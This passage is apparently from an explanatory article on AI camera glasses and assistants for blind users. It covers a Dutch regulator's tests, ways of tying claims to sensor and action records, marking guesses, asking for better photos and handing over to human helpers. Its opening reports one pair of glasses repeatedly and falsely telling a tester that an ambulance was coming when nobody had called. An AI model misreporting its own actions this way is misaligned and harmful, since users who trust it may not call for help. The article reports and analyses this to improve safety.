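Assistants also make claims that cannot be checked with a camera. In November 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a study of six pairs of AI camera glasses. According to Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*, the authority tested two of them extensively in simulated situations. In one, a tester asked how to resuscitate someone, and one pair of glasses repeatedly told the tester that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called the emergency services.

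Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP* points out that a user who believed this might not call 112, the European emergency number. Two pairs are too small a sample to show how often such errors happen. The authority also withheld the names of the manufacturers and AI models because the research was a sample and not a ranking of products, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice*, so outsiders can't investigate why the glasses made the claim. One plausible explanation is the language prior, since "an ambulance is on its way" is a common sentence in conversations about emergencies.

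A perfect detector wouldn't have prevented this, because the claim isn't about anything in view. An assistant that can act, or that users might expect to act, needs records of its actions as well as records of the scene. For the emergency call, the rules could look like this:

| Claim | Record it needs |
|---|---|
| "I am calling 112." | A call to 112 in progress |
| "I have called 112." | A call to 112 that someone answered |
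| "An ambulance is on its way." | Confirmation from the emergency service |
| "I have not called 112." | A complete call log with no such call |

These rules are much easier to enforce than rules about knives. The device creates every entry in its own call log, so the closed-world assumption, which is risky for a detector, works here. The log doesn't support "Nobody has called 112", though, because a bystander may have called on another phone. If the glasses can't make calls, the safest reply is "I can't call for help. Call 112 now."

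The glasses also made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings, tasks for which a person with poor sight might well want such a device. The authority recognises this use but, according to ID.nl's *AI-camerabril kopen?*, says the answers have to be right because people would rely on them. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, told Metro in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen* (2026) that the current glasses are not suitable for anyone, including people with low vision. The authority has not ruled out a ban, but it says that any ban would have to take into account the people who benefit from the glasses. Many of the people at risk from the glasses' mistakes would also lose help if the glasses were banned.

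### Marking what is detected and what is inferred

An assistant could mark claims that have no sensor record as guesses instead of dropping them all. In the kitchen, it might answer, "There is a cup on the table. I'm guessing there's coffee in it." The listener still gets the guess and knows that it is a guess.

Code should decide which claims to mark as guesses, since a language model could label a nonexistent bowl as detected. The program would leave a claim unchanged if it follows from a perception record, and otherwise add "I'm guessing" or remove it. Some guesses would still go unmarked, because splitting sentences into claims is error-prone.

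Labels also take time to hear, because a listener can't skip each "I detected" and "I'm guessing" the way a reader can skip a coloured mark on a screen. Marking only the guesses keeps most answers short. A brief tone or a second voice might be faster still, though an extra sound is unwelcome next to a busy road.

Something labelled "detected" may still be wrong. If the detector has mistaken a round lid for a bowl, the label makes the error more convincing. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may already trust an answer because it is specific, long or human-sounding. A word such as "detected" could easily have the same effect.

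The evidence that marking helps is weak. Zhao and colleagues report that VIA-Agent performed worse without the principle behind its hedged answers. But the system also drops low-confidence claims under that principle, so the result doesn't show what the hedges contribute. A useful experiment would give blind users the same true and false claims with and without marks, and measure which ones they act on or check.

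### Asking for another photo

Some questions can't be answered well because the photo is blurred, taken too close, or missing the relevant part. An assistant can then ask for a better photo, and *VIABLE* counts it as a failure if it doesn't. Medicine bottles are one example. An evaluation cited in the diary study found that two older reading aids, Seeing AI and OrCam, recognised every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

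The request has to be one that a blind person can follow, such as "Turn the bottle a quarter turn to the left and hold it still" rather than "Centre the label", which assumes that the user can see where the label is. After several photos, code could compare the text reader's records and read out the dose only if they agree. This would catch some errors that a single photo can't reveal, but the records could still agree on a wrong dose if the same glare hid the same digit each time.

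This approach suits someone sitting at a table with a bottle, but not someone walking. One interviewee wanted obstacle warnings for walking to be accurate "to half a second". An assistant that can't make out the path should tell the user immediately, because the user may reach an obstacle before it gets a better picture.

### Handing over to a person

A sighted person can often help when the AI assistant can't. Be My Eyes and Aira connect blind users with sighted assistants over live video, and an analysis of 10,022 Aira calls found that people used the service for reading, shopping and social events, among other things. Human assistants often ask for context before they answer, so they can learn that the caller wants the cup with the chipped handle, which an AI can't tell just from detecting a cup.

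Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues treat successful conversations of this kind as the standard for AI assistants. They propose nine behaviours for safe and useful guidance, which they call the "visual assistant" skill, and suggest that developers train models on real conversations between blind people and human assistants. Developers could also describe the behaviours in the system prompt and let users adjust them for different tasks. Someone checking tablets might choose strict answers, while the sculptor might allow more interpretation.

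Human helpers, however, aren't always available and can make mistakes. Earlier services that relied on volunteers often had long delays. Some users don't want a stranger to see their mail or their bathroom. The assistant should therefore offer to pass the question to a person and let the user decide, particularly when the question involves medicine or physical danger and the records are weak or contradictory.

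If the user agrees, the assistant can pass the question and photo to a volunteer so that the user doesn't have to start again. It should probably hold back its own guess at first, because a volunteer who has just read "200 mg" may be more likely to see 200 on a blurred label. The assistant should say "You're connected" only once the call log records that someone has answered.
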